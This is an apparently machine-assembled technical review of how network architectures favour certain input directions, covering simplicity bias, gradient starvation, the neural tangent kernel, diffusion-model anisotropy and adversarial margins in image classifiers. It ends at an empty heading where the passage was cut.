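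The digits in their image test may have had more than one advantage. Besides needing a simpler boundary, they are plain bright shapes on a dark background, so they may also produce larger signals in directions the network favours more. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because researchers lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer.

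### A linear feature against a circular one

Movahedi and colleagues tested shape and direction together, using inputs of the form

x = ε·y·u₁ + z + ω.

The first term is a linear feature, as in D(v). The second, z, is a random point on a circle in the plane of two other directions, u₂ and u₃, and the circle's radius depends on the class. The last term, ω, is noise perpendicular to all three directions. A network can classify x by its position along u₁, which needs only a flat boundary, or by its distance from the centre of the circles, which needs a curved one. If the radii were 1 and 2, the best straight line in the plane of the circles would classify only two thirds of the points correctly.

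The researchers kept the circles in directions with large eigenvalues in G and moved the linear feature to different positions in the ranking. They trained an MLP, a LeNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They measured how well each network classified using each feature alone.

When the linear feature was in a favoured direction, the networks relied on it and did no better than chance on the circles. As the linear feature moved to less favoured directions, they gradually relied more on the circles. An MLP has a nearly flat G, so this explanation gives no reason to expect its choice to depend on the linear feature's direction.

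This experiment is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 one that a feature's direction can matter more than its simplicity, because both features have known shapes and positions. It also shows that the complicated feature does not have to be a photograph. The change was gradual here, so the sudden switch with CIFAR-10 may not be typical.

The circles always had the advantage of favoured directions, so this test does not show how much their shape mattered. A related experiment helps with that. Movahedi and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images artificial labels that depended only on the image's component along one direction u. They used three rules, based on the sign of

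- the component itself plus a constant, which gives a linear boundary;
- the square of the component plus a constant;
- the sine of the component plus a constant.

They ranked the directions by combining G with the variation in the images. They trained LeNet, ResNet-18 and a ViT until every network classified all its training images correctly. For all three rules, test accuracy was lower when u was in a less favoured direction. The decline was sharper for the more complex rules, which the networks could learn only in directions with larger eigenvalues. Simplicity therefore still helps, but a network can use a complex feature in a favourable direction instead of a simple one in a very unfavourable direction.

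### When simplicity is unhelpful

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a preference for simple functions is always useful. They changed the activation function, the non-linear function each unit applies to its input. Earlier work had found that the rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a major source of the simplicity bias.

They trained the activation function itself instead of choosing another standard one. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function's shape to improve the network's performance on validation data. Each round started with new random weights, so the resulting function had to work for more than one initialisation. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up the rises and falls in its output along straight lines between pairs of training examples.

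On four standard image-classification datasets, the new functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth function already in wide use. But the new functions were clearly better when networks had to output the class number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of the digit 7. They also closed the gap between MLPs and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change such as a different day of the week can greatly change the answer. In these cases, the improvement generally came with more complex functions, although the best complexity varied between tabular datasets.

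Teney and colleagues then tested feature choice on collages that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 image, both of which indicated the class. An MLP with ReLU used only the digit and scored at chance (10 per cent) when it had to use the CIFAR-10 image. The researchers trained one activation function to favour the CIFAR-10 image and another to favour the digit, and each shifted networks towards using the intended feature.

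This control was only partial. Even with the function designed for CIFAR-10 images, the network classified those images less accurately than a network trained without the digits, and after enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. The search also used validation data in which only the intended feature predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature the network should use.

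The collage experiment also shows that NADs cannot capture everything about how an architecture affects feature choice. G gives no useful ranking for an MLP, whatever its activation function, yet changing that function changed which feature the network learned. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise describes simplicity as only one of many inductive biases that networks probably have.

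The evidence suggests that when several features lie in directions an architecture favours about equally, networks with standard activation functions tend to use the feature with the simplest boundary and may ignore the others completely. Ortiz-Jiménez et al. and Movahedi et al. refute the stronger claim that networks always prefer a linear boundary to a curved one, though it may still be a reasonable approximation for ordinary MLPs.

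### Why one feature can crowd out another

A preference for one feature does not explain why a network does not also learn the other. One possible reason is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features of different strengths in networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

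With two classes, the network's output f is called a logit, and its sign determines the predicted class. The cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−y·f)), and its slope with respect to f has the size

1 / (1 + e^(y·f)).

This factor scales the example's contribution to every weight update. It is 0.5 when the logit is zero and only about 0.007 once the logit reaches 5 in favour of the correct class. The network can reach that point using a single feature, and the example will then contribute very little to learning any other.

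In the linear model with two channels, suppose the first feature's contribution to the logit grows 100 times as fast as the second's. When the first contributes 5, the second contributes only 0.05, and both are growing at less than a seventieth of their initial speed. For the second to contribute even 0.5, the first would have to contribute 50. Training never gets there in practice, because both would by then be growing at about 2 × 10⁻²² of their initial speed.

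This kind of crowding out can happen with cross-entropy, and the earlier example with x₂ = 3y showed a similar effect with squared error.

For two classes and two features of unequal strength, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one if the features interact slightly during training. The proof assumes a very wide network whose output changes approximately linearly with its weights, so they ran experiments to check whether the effect also appears in ordinary networks.

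In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

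A penalty on large logits did restore it. This method, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with one proportional to the squared logit, f². This discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature.

They also tested the penalty on coloured digits. The colour usually matched the label in the training data but usually contradicted it in the test data. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour, but it had also learned to use the digit's shape. However, the researchers used the test conditions to tune the method, so the result shows that the penalty can bring back a neglected feature, but not that it would do so without that information.

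Gradient starvation could explain why CNNs ignored one of two sufficient channels. The CNNs would first learn the feature in the direction their architecture favours more, and the resulting large logits would then stop them from learning the other. The same mechanism is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks learned the complex features only when the linear one was absent. But it is not needed to explain why a CNN fails to learn in some directions even when it has no other feature to use.

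These experiments do not test that explanation for NADs. Pezeshki and colleagues used other kinds of data, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy and made no comparison that would isolate starvation. One could test the explanation by choosing two directions that ResNet-18 can learn individually, but only one of which it uses when both are present, and then training on both with spectral decoupling. If starvation is the cause, the network should now use the neglected direction and classify well above chance when the favoured one carries no signal.

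## Do the preferred directions persist during training and in other architectures?

NADs come from untrained networks, but training changes all the weights. This made no difference in the earlier small linear examples, because the architecture fixed the factors that favoured one direction over another. A deep network also trains its early layers, so in principle it could learn to amplify a direction that it barely responded to at first. One way to test this is to track the gradient covariance G during training.

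Movahedi and colleagues do this with a matrix Gₜ, which they compute like G but from networks each trained for a time t. The networks differ in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. Movahedi and colleagues prove a rule for how Gₜ starts to change in two simple kinds of network, and conjecture that a similar rule holds for other architectures and for the rest of training.

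### How the slopes start to change

Take the earlier linear network with two features,

f(x) = s₁θ₁x₁ + s₂θ₂x₂,

where the architecture fixes s₁ and s₂. If the weights θ₁ and θ₂ start at independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1, G has s₁² and s₂² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let S be the data covariance, which here means the sum of x times its own transpose over the training inputs. If the features are uncorrelated, S is also diagonal, with entries Σx₁² and Σx₂².

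With half the squared error as the loss, the squared slope along x₂ changes as follows:

1. Gradient descent changes θ₂ at the rate −s₂·Σx₂(f − y).
2. The squared slope s₂²θ₂² therefore changes at the rate −2s₂³θ₂·Σx₂(f − y).
3. Averaging over the random weights removes the terms with y and x₁, because θ₂ has mean zero and is independent of θ₁. This leaves −2s₂⁴·Σx₂².

The result is −2 times the second diagonal entry of the matrix product GSG, in which the architecture's preference (G) appears twice and the variation in the data (S) appears once. The next table compares a network that favours the first feature, with G = diag(1, 0.1), and one without a preference, with G = diag(1, 1). Each pair of numbers in the table gives the relative speed of change along the two features.

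| Data covariance S | GSG when G = diag(1, 0.1) | GSG when G = diag(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 |
| diag(1, 10) | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 10 |
| diag(1, 100) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 100 |

A tenfold preference in G causes a hundredfold difference in the speed of change, so the data must vary 100 times as much along the second feature to offset it.

The minus sign means the average squared slope falls at first. Training starts to remove the network's random response before building up much of a learned one. GSG therefore shows where the slopes change, but a large entry does not mean that they grow.

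### Two theorems and two conjectures

Both theorems assume squared error and describe only the first instant of training. In both, the similarity of two matrices is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, with each matrix treated as a long list of numbers. A similarity of 1 means that one matrix is a multiple of the other, possibly a negative one.

Theorem 3.1 covers an MLP with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. As the layer's width and the number of inputs grow, the similarity between the rate of change of G and the data covariance S approaches 1. This agrees with the last column of the table, because an MLP's G is a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes GSG a multiple of S.

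Theorem 3.2 covers a CNN with one convolutional layer, no non-linear activation, and global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. As the number of channels grows, the similarity between the rate of change and GSG approaches 1.

Movahedi and colleagues also prove that the labels do not affect this initial change in G on average if the last layer starts with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero. The average change therefore depends on the inputs and the architecture.

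The remaining claims are conjectures. Conjecture 1 extends the GSG rule to all neural networks at the start of training. Conjecture 2, the geometric invariance hypothesis, is that the slopes change mainly within the leading directions of GSG throughout training. If so, the slopes along directions that are weak in G should stay nearly unchanged, and the network should be unable to build a decision boundary that depends on those directions.

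The preferences are certain to persist during training in one special case, the earlier network that averages two pixels. Its eigenvalue for the difference between the pixels is zero, so no amount of training can make it respond to that direction. Deep networks usually have small eigenvalues instead of zeros, and Movahedi and colleagues describe their invariance as a matter of degree.

The two ways of stating the hypothesis can also contradict each other. If S were diag(1, 1000) in the table, GSG would be diag(1, 10) for the network that favours the first feature, and the slopes would change most along the direction that is weak in G. The claim that weak directions stay unchanged is therefore reliable only when the data do not vary far more in those directions than in the others.

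### Tests on trained networks

#### Circles in different planes

In one test, the two classes form concentric circles in a plane of a high-dimensional input space. All other directions contain only noise, so the circles are the only clue to the label, unlike in the earlier test, which had a competing linear feature. An MLP can learn the circular boundary in any plane, but ResNet-18 seldom did so when Movahedi and colleagues chose the plane at random.

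They then compared two planes that shared one strongly favoured axis. When the other axis was also favoured, ResNet-18 found the circular boundary for every initialisation and order of examples. When the other axis was weak in G, the network missed the signal along it and fit noise in favoured directions instead. Because these networks were trained, the result supports the practical claim that an initial weakness can last, although the experiment did not measure Gₜ.

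#### Tracking the gradient covariance

To measure Gₜ directly, Movahedi and colleagues trained an MLP, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) to distinguish animals from other objects in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each. They report clear evidence that Gₜ became more similar to GSG near the start of training. For the MLP, S and GSG gave virtually identical results, but for the other networks, Gₜ was more similar to GSG than to S. The pattern also appeared in an MLP and three CNNs trained on random labels.

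They consider the similarities significant because two random vectors with 3,072 entries, the number of values in a colour image, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline is too low for the matrices involved, which have no negative eigenvalues. The identity matrix, for example, has a similarity of at least 0.018 with every covariance matrix of that size. Some similarity between Gₜ and GSG is also to be expected because Gₜ starts out as G.

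The rise is better evidence, but it can't be the effect the theorems describe, because subtracting a small multiple of GSG from G makes the two matrices less similar. The rise must come from what the networks learn slightly later, so it is relevant to the conjectures. The estimates are rougher than those for untrained networks because they average 25 trained networks instead of 10,000 random ones.

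#### Random labels and reversed covariance

In another test, Movahedi and colleagues generated Gaussian inputs with random labels. One dataset had G as its covariance, so the inputs varied most in favoured directions. The other had the same eigenvalues in reverse order. Gₜ changed very little from one pass through the reversed data to the next.

The two-feature network with G = diag(1, 0.1) shows why. If the data covariance S equals G, then GSG = diag(1, 0.001). If the two variances are swapped, so that S = diag(0.1, 1), then GSG = diag(0.1, 0.01). The largest change is then a tenth as fast, but it is still along the favoured feature, even though the data now vary less along it.

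However, the measure is a single number for the whole matrix, so it shows that Gₜ changes slowly on reversed data, as the hypothesis predicts, but not which directions stay fixed. Identifying those would require tracking the squared slope along each direction separately.

More training weakened the effect. As the number of examples for ResNet-18 rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the network became better at fitting the random labels of the reversed data. The larger datasets also meant more weight updates, and when the researchers increased the batch size to keep the number of updates constant, the network again had difficulty fitting the labels. They suggest that after a long enough path through weight space, the initial G no longer influences the network. This limits the hypothesis, since Conjecture 2 covers all of training.

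#### Which labels a network can learn

The effect on test accuracy lasted longer. The earlier test, which labelled photographs by a linear, quadratic or sine rule, ranked directions by combining G with the variation in the images, so that variation could have caused part of the decline in accuracy. Movahedi and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic inputs that vary about equally in every direction. The MLP was about equally accurate for all directions under every labelling rule, but the accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and the ViT still followed the eigenvalues of G.

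The ranking of directions held under several changes to training. It held for a LeNet trained on about 50,000 examples, as many as it had weights, so the effect does not require far more weights than examples. It also held for ResNet-18 at learning rates from 0.001 to 1. The smallest rate reduced accuracy, but the preference for directions with large eigenvalues remained even at the largest. All these ResNets fit their training data perfectly, so those that did badly in weak directions must have memorised examples using something other than those directions.

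Two further experiments used ordinary labels. In the first, the researchers removed directions in which the animal images vary a lot but G is weak, then trained networks on what remained. LeNet, ResNet-18 and the ViT lost less accuracy than when the researchers removed random directions with a similar share of the variation. In the second, they ranked whole CIFAR-10 images by how much of their energy lies in directions where G is strong, and discarded the lowest-ranked half. ResNet-18 then scored 73.2 per cent and the ViT 52.2 per cent, compared with 71.8 and 51.5 per cent after random deletion. G therefore gives some information about which parts of real data a network will use, but its practical value here is small.

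#### Vision transformers and normalisation

The ViT results extend the idea beyond convolutional networks. The ViT's G has a repeating pattern and a wide range of eigenvalues, like ResNet-18's, and the model's accuracy varied with those eigenvalues in the same way. But the model was small and not very accurate. With only a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 images missing, it scored 62.0 per cent, less than LeNet's 65.0 and ResNet-18's 78.6.

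The networks in the photograph experiments also had no normalisation layers. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network according to their spread over a batch of examples. A ViT normally uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each example separately. With batch normalisation, G depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Movahedi and colleagues prove this for a simple CNN, where image patches with more variation get less weight. They removed the normalisation layers because the exact matrix was difficult to compute in practice. Their results on photographs therefore do not establish that G predicts equally well for the standard versions of these networks.

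They make no claims about very large models either. Their networks had at most a few million weights.

### The neural tangent kernel

A different theory gives a reason why a ranking from before training might hold to the end. It describes learning by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is defined for two inputs x and x′ as

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′).

Here ∇_θ f(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output at x with respect to all the weights, and the kernel determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

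For the two-feature network, Θ(x, x′) = s₁²x₁x₁′ + s₂²x₂x₂′. With s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.1, training on one example affects the network's output on others ten times as strongly through x₁ as through x₂. This kernel does not change during training, because the derivatives do not depend on the weights.

In a deep network, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights depend on the weights themselves, so the kernel changes during training. But for certain kinds of initialisation, this change shrinks to zero as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, the output is a linear function of the weights throughout training, and the initial kernel determines which functions the network learns easily. A network of ordinary width follows this theory only approximately, and only while its weights stay close to their initial values.

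Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard connected the kernel to NADs in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021). They measured how well a target function g fits the kernel by its alignment, the average of g(x)Θ(x, x′)g(x′) over pairs of inputs. High alignment suggests that g is easy to learn, although the inequality behind this gives only a lower limit on its difficulty. For the linear target g(x) = uᵀx and standard Gaussian inputs, they proved that

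alignment = ‖E[∇²f]·u‖²,

where ∇²f contains the derivatives of the output with respect to one weight and one input value.

The theorem gives another way to compute NADs, as the directions u that rank highest by this formula. This method relies on the mixed derivatives that the original NAD work considered but did not use because the estimates were noisy. In the two-feature network, the alignments s₁² and s₂² are also the entries of G, so both methods give the same ranking.

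Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the new ranking by training CNNs on D(v) datasets, with v taken from the ranking. The networks used GeLU activations, which avoid the problem with exact gradients in the original work. The CNNs generalised better in directions with higher alignment, as the kernel at initialisation had predicted.

#### Where the approximation fails

The initial kernel does not predict how accurate a network will be. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared each network with its linearised version, which keeps that kernel throughout training, and found that the real networks were much more accurate on D(v).

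Real networks were less accurate than linearised ones on another set of tasks, in which the researchers labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of an eigenfunction of the kernel. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs that a linearised network learns at a rate set by one eigenvalue, and both kinds of model were less accurate for smaller eigenvalues. When the task was instead to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, some real networks had a large advantage, mostly with larger training sets.

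The kernel also changes a lot during training. The researchers projected the vector of labels for 12,000 images onto the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors on those images. The table gives the projection's length as a percentage of the label vector's length. For random labels, it would be about 6 per cent.

| | MLP | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| After training | 63.6 | 83.0 | 96.7 |
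| Test accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 75.0 | 81.4 |

Training makes the kernel favour the function that the network is learning but largely preserves its initial ranking of the others. When LeNet learned the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with that function rose far more than its alignment with any of the other first 1,000 eigenfunctions, whose relative order changed little.

That adaptation speeds up learning but can reduce test accuracy. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the 400th eigenfunction and two linearised models on the same task, one with the network's initial kernel and one with its final kernel. The model with the final kernel fit the training data faster but generalised much worse. So the NTK supports the initial ranking of tasks, but it does not accurately describe how a real network reaches its solution.

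### Diffusion models and the reversed order

The networks discussed so far are classifiers. An image generator's architecture could also favour some directions over others in the images it produces. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) studies this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

Such a model learns the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which points towards more likely images. During training, the program adds noise to real images and the network learns to estimate that noise. The score can be calculated from this estimate. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction of the estimated score while lowering the noise level.

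Floros and colleagues define score anisotropy directions (SADs) as perpendicular directions in output space, ranked by how well the network can generate data along them. They estimate these directions from untrained networks, as with NADs, but replace G with the average product of the network's output and its transpose. This matrix measures how strongly a random network's output varies along each direction, whereas G measures how strongly a classifier's output responds to changes in its input.

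The tests of the ranking used simple datasets of 16 × 16 images that vary along only one direction. For each direction, a new model was trained on 10,000 images, and the distribution of its output was compared with the true one. Two common designs, a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer (DiT), both matched the true distribution better for directions with small eigenvalues, the opposite of the order in classifiers.

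In the U-Net, the large eigenvalues belonged to low frequencies, so the network modelled broad patterns worst. Some details of its preferences came from individual layers. For instance, the default method of resizing images inside the network made its response to a central dot lopsided.

The DiT had no such order of frequencies. Its last layer treats all patches alike, so its matrix cannot have more distinct eigenvalues than there are patches. A 16 × 16 image has 256 output directions, but with 4 × 4 pixel patches they can have at most 16 distinct eigenvalues. Many directions therefore share an eigenvalue, which Floros and colleagues interpret as a weaker inductive bias than that of the convolutional network.

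#### Why small eigenvalues help here

To classify D(v), a network must respond strongly along v, where the classes differ. A diffusion model for data that vary only along v must do the opposite and respond most strongly in all the other directions, because any variation there is noise.

Suppose the clean data vary only along v, with variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The best estimate of the score multiplies the component along v by −1/(1 + σ²) and every other component by −1/σ². For σ = 0.1, these factors are −0.99 and −100, so the typical size of the output is about 1 along v and 10 in each other direction. An untrained network with small outputs along v starts closer to this pattern.

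Floros and colleagues make a more general argument. They use Markov's inequality, as in the case for NADs, to bound the share of random networks whose estimated log-density changes steeply along v. A steep change helps a classifier separate the classes, but it is a fault in a generator whose data extend along v, because moving along v should lead from one likely image to another. The argument is heuristic, since a random network's output is only loosely the score of any distribution.

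They also prove a theorem about training speed in a linear network that ends in a fixed transformation with unequal eigenvalues. When the network is trained on data along one of that transformation's eigenvectors, gradient descent converges faster on average for the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue and at the same rate for all the others, so speed alone cannot explain the full ranking of directions.

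The rest comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Even the best network makes errors along v, because the data and noise in that component can't be separated exactly. These errors keep disturbing the weights, and the fixed transformation scales the variance of the disturbance by the eigenvalue for v. In a simulation with five dimensions, the errors for the first four eigenvectors were similar early in training. Later, when random disturbances dominated, the errors were larger for eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

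This may be another reason for the contrast with D(v), where v determines every label exactly, so a perfect classifier makes no such errors. But Floros and colleagues do not consider their setup directly comparable with the classifier experiments, and they leave the contrast for future work. The matrices differ, so the reversal does not show that an architecture's NADs change order when it generates images.

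#### Rotating real images

For real images, Floros and colleagues rotated the data before training a U-Net and reversed the rotation afterwards, which loses no information. One rotation aligned the directions in which the images vary most with the eigenvectors that have the smallest eigenvalues, and another aligned them with those that have the largest. They compared both rotations with unrotated data on handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10.

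The first rotation gave the closest match to the true distribution on all three datasets, even though a rotation of this kind can scramble the local patterns that convolution normally exploits. On the digits, many of the unrotated model's samples contained no digit, while the model with the opposite rotation produced too many 1s. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, reversing the NADs had reduced accuracy.

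The score in these comparisons measures how much the generated and real distributions differ along many random directions. Floros and colleagues do not expect it to reflect how good the images look. The largest images were only 56 × 56 pixels, so it is unknown whether a rotation would also help a full-scale image generator.

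## How do preferred directions expose a network to small perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the classifier's prediction. A network is easiest to fool along the directions it responds to most strongly, because a small step in those directions changes the output a lot. An architecture that biases training towards certain directions may therefore make the network vulnerable to small perturbations along them, even when its held-out accuracy is perfect.

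### Slope and distance to the boundary

By the first-order approximation from the derivation of G, a small change d to the input x alters the output by about dᵀ∇f(x).

With two classes, the prediction changes when the output crosses zero. A step along a unit direction u gets there after a distance of about

|f(x)| / |uᵀ∇f(x)|.

The shortest route from the input to the decision boundary follows the gradient. Its length, called the margin, is approximately |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

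Suppose the gradient covariance G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 along two directions. These eigenvalues are mean squared slopes, so the typical slopes are 1 and 0.1. If the output is 2, the boundary is typically 2 away along the steeper direction and 20 away along the flatter one.

However, many weak directions can add up. If a network also has a slope of 0.1 along each of 1,000 perpendicular directions, the part of its gradient in those directions has length 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.16. A perturbation spread over all of them reaches the boundary at a distance of 2/3.16 = 0.63, compared with 2 along the single steep direction. A low eigenvalue therefore protects a network against changes along its own direction, but not against changes that combine many low-eigenvalue directions.

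G also describes untrained networks, but attackers target trained ones. The argument therefore applies only to the extent that training preserves the initial ranking of directions. In experiments by Movahedi and colleagues, training partly preserved it.

### What it costs to rely on one feature

Feature choice affects the margin too. Take the images with two channels from the earlier experiment, where the signal has size 1 in one channel and 0.5 in the other. Ignoring the noise, every positive example lies at (1, 0.5) in the plane of the two signals, and every negative one at (−1, −0.5). If a network has slopes w₁ and w₂ along the two signals and a flat boundary through the origin, its margin is

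(w₁ + 0.5·w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²).

The boundary with the largest possible margin is perpendicular to the line between the two classes and has slopes in the ratio 1 to 0.5. Its margin is 1.25/√1.25 = √1.25 ≈ 1.118. A network that uses only the larger signal has a margin of 1, and one that uses only the smaller signal has a margin of 0.5. All three classify every held-out example correctly, but defeating the network with the largest margin takes a perturbation about 2.2 times as large as defeating the one that uses only the smaller signal.

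The earlier linear model of how size and direction trade off also predicts when this happens. In that model, gradient descent starting from zero makes the slope along each signal proportional to the signal's size times its eigenvalue in G. This gives the following margins:

| Second eigenvalue divided by first | Slopes along the two signals | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 and 0.005 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.118 |
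| 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.894 |
| 100 | 1 and 50 | 0.520 |

A strong preference substantially reduces the margin only when it favours the smaller signal. If it favours the larger one, the margin falls by about a tenth.

These idealised figures assume a flat boundary and a network that ignores the noise completely. Real networks also learn some of the noise, which brings the boundary closer. The general pattern still matches the ResNet-18 decision boundaries that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues plotted. When both signals lay along top-ranked NADs, the network behaved like a classifier with the largest possible margin. When either signal lay along one of the last NADs, it behaved almost like a decision stump, a rule that compares a single feature with a threshold.

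### Measuring margins in chosen directions

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured margins within chosen subspaces to find where the boundaries of trained networks lie. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations. The margin of an input x in a subspace S is the length of the shortest perturbation in S that changes the prediction.

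Nobody can calculate the margin exactly for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it with DeepFool, an existing algorithm that they restricted to the subspace. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to where that approximation places the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. A shorter perturbation may exist, so the result can overestimate the margin. The researchers let pixels leave their valid range because they wanted to measure distances rather than create plausible images.

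They first tried the method on a dataset with a known answer, a randomly rotated version of D(v) with 100 dimensions, ε = 5 and σ = 1. They trained an MLP with ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 examples, and it classified every test example correctly. They also trained a logistic regression. The table gives the median margin over 1,000 examples, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

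| Where the perturbation may lie | MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Along v, which carries the label | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| Anywhere in the 99 dimensions perpendicular to v | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.9) |
| In a random 3-dimensional subspace perpendicular to v | 102.0 (30.7–229.5) | 193.0 (185.0–201.2) |
| In a random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole input space | 27.9 (17.2–80.6) | 12.1 (11.6–12.6) |

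The boundary is much closer along v than in any other direction, so the MLP relies mainly on the feature that determines the label. But the noise still has some effect on its output. When DeepFool could search all 99 noise directions, it found a perturbation only about five times as long as the one along v. With only three of these directions, the perturbation it found was about 40 times as long, because three directions contain only a small part of the network's total response to noise.

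The noise in each example has a typical length of √99, or about 10, which is close to the median margin of 12.36. The MLP still makes no errors on the test set, because random noise rarely points toward the nearest part of the boundary. Accuracy on noisy data is therefore a poor guide to how a network responds to deliberately chosen perturbations.

Even a linear classifier gives the noise some weight, because a finite training set always contains accidental correlations between noise and labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse a linear classifier after a single training step. Its weight along v is Nε, where N is the number of examples, while its weight in each noise direction has a typical size of σ√N. With their settings, these values are 50,000 and 100. More data would increase the ratio between them, but it would remain finite.

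#### Why the median is 2.50

The dataset's definition should place the two classes at +5 and −5 along v when ε = 5. A boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each class, twice the measured median. The paper describes the median as ε/2 but doesn't explain the factor of 2. The logistic regression has the same median, so the cause isn't specific to the MLP.

The spread of the logistic regression's margins suggests that the classes were at +2.5 and −2.5, with ε as the gap between them, although the paper never states this. With a flat boundary, margins along v differ between examples only because the classifier responds slightly to their noise. The ratio of the two median margins, 2.49/38.3 = 0.065, is the classifier's total slope in the noise directions divided by its slope along v, so the margins along v should have a standard deviation of 0.065σ. The published percentiles imply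 a standard deviation of about 0.064, so σ was about 1, as the paper states. If the measurements had halved every distance, σ would have appeared to be about 0.5. The comparison between directions is the same under either explanation.

### Margins across image frequencies

Nobody knows in advance which directions matter in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a set of perpendicular cosine waves similar to the Fourier basis. They measured margins in small groups of neighbouring frequencies, from the lowest to the highest.

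For a LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the distance to the decision boundary was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, this distance varied much less across frequencies, which suggests that the network used features from the whole range.

The measured margins depend on the choice of basis. Repeating the measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random perpendicular directions gave about the same margin in every subspace. Each random subspace contains a little of every steep direction, which hides the differences between them, just as random choices of v hid the differences in accuracy on D(v).

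The cosine basis could also hide differences that depend on NADs. DenseNet-121's NADs are not ordered from low to high frequency, so its margins could be even across frequencies but very uneven across NADs. For MNIST and ImageNet, small margins at low frequencies would be expected if the preferred directions were mostly low-frequency, but also if the useful information in the images were at low frequencies.

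Measuring margins along the NADs would be a more direct test, and a method for computing slopes in any basis already exists. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari (2023) proves that applying a change of basis to the ordinary input gradient gives the gradient in the new basis. A Fourier transform of the gradient therefore gives the slope along every wave. Multiplying the gradient by Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the NADs, would likewise give the slope along every NAD. Krishnamachari used the Fourier version and found that vision models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

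### One perturbation for many images

An ordinary adversarial perturbation is specific to one image. If a network is steep along the same directions at most inputs, a single perturbation should work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such perturbations exist for several networks trained on ImageNet. Their algorithm builds up a perturbation v as follows:

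1. It takes an image and checks whether adding v already changes the network's prediction.
2. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that does, and adds that change to v.
3. If v is now larger than a set limit, it shrinks v back to the limit.
4. It repeats these steps for all the images until v fools a large enough share of them.

The researchers used 10,000 training images and limited v to a length of 2,000, about 4 per cent of the length of an average image. People could hardly see the perturbations, but on 50,000 new images they changed between 82.0 and 90.3 per cent of predictions, depending on which of six networks was tested. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed the network's predictions on more than 30 per cent of new images.

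The number of classes may help explain these high rates. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, a fixed vector pushes every image towards the same side, so it can change predictions for only one of the classes. With 1,000 classes, pushing nearly every image towards a few labels changes nearly every prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this pattern in GoogLeNet, where most perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels.

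#### Shared directions

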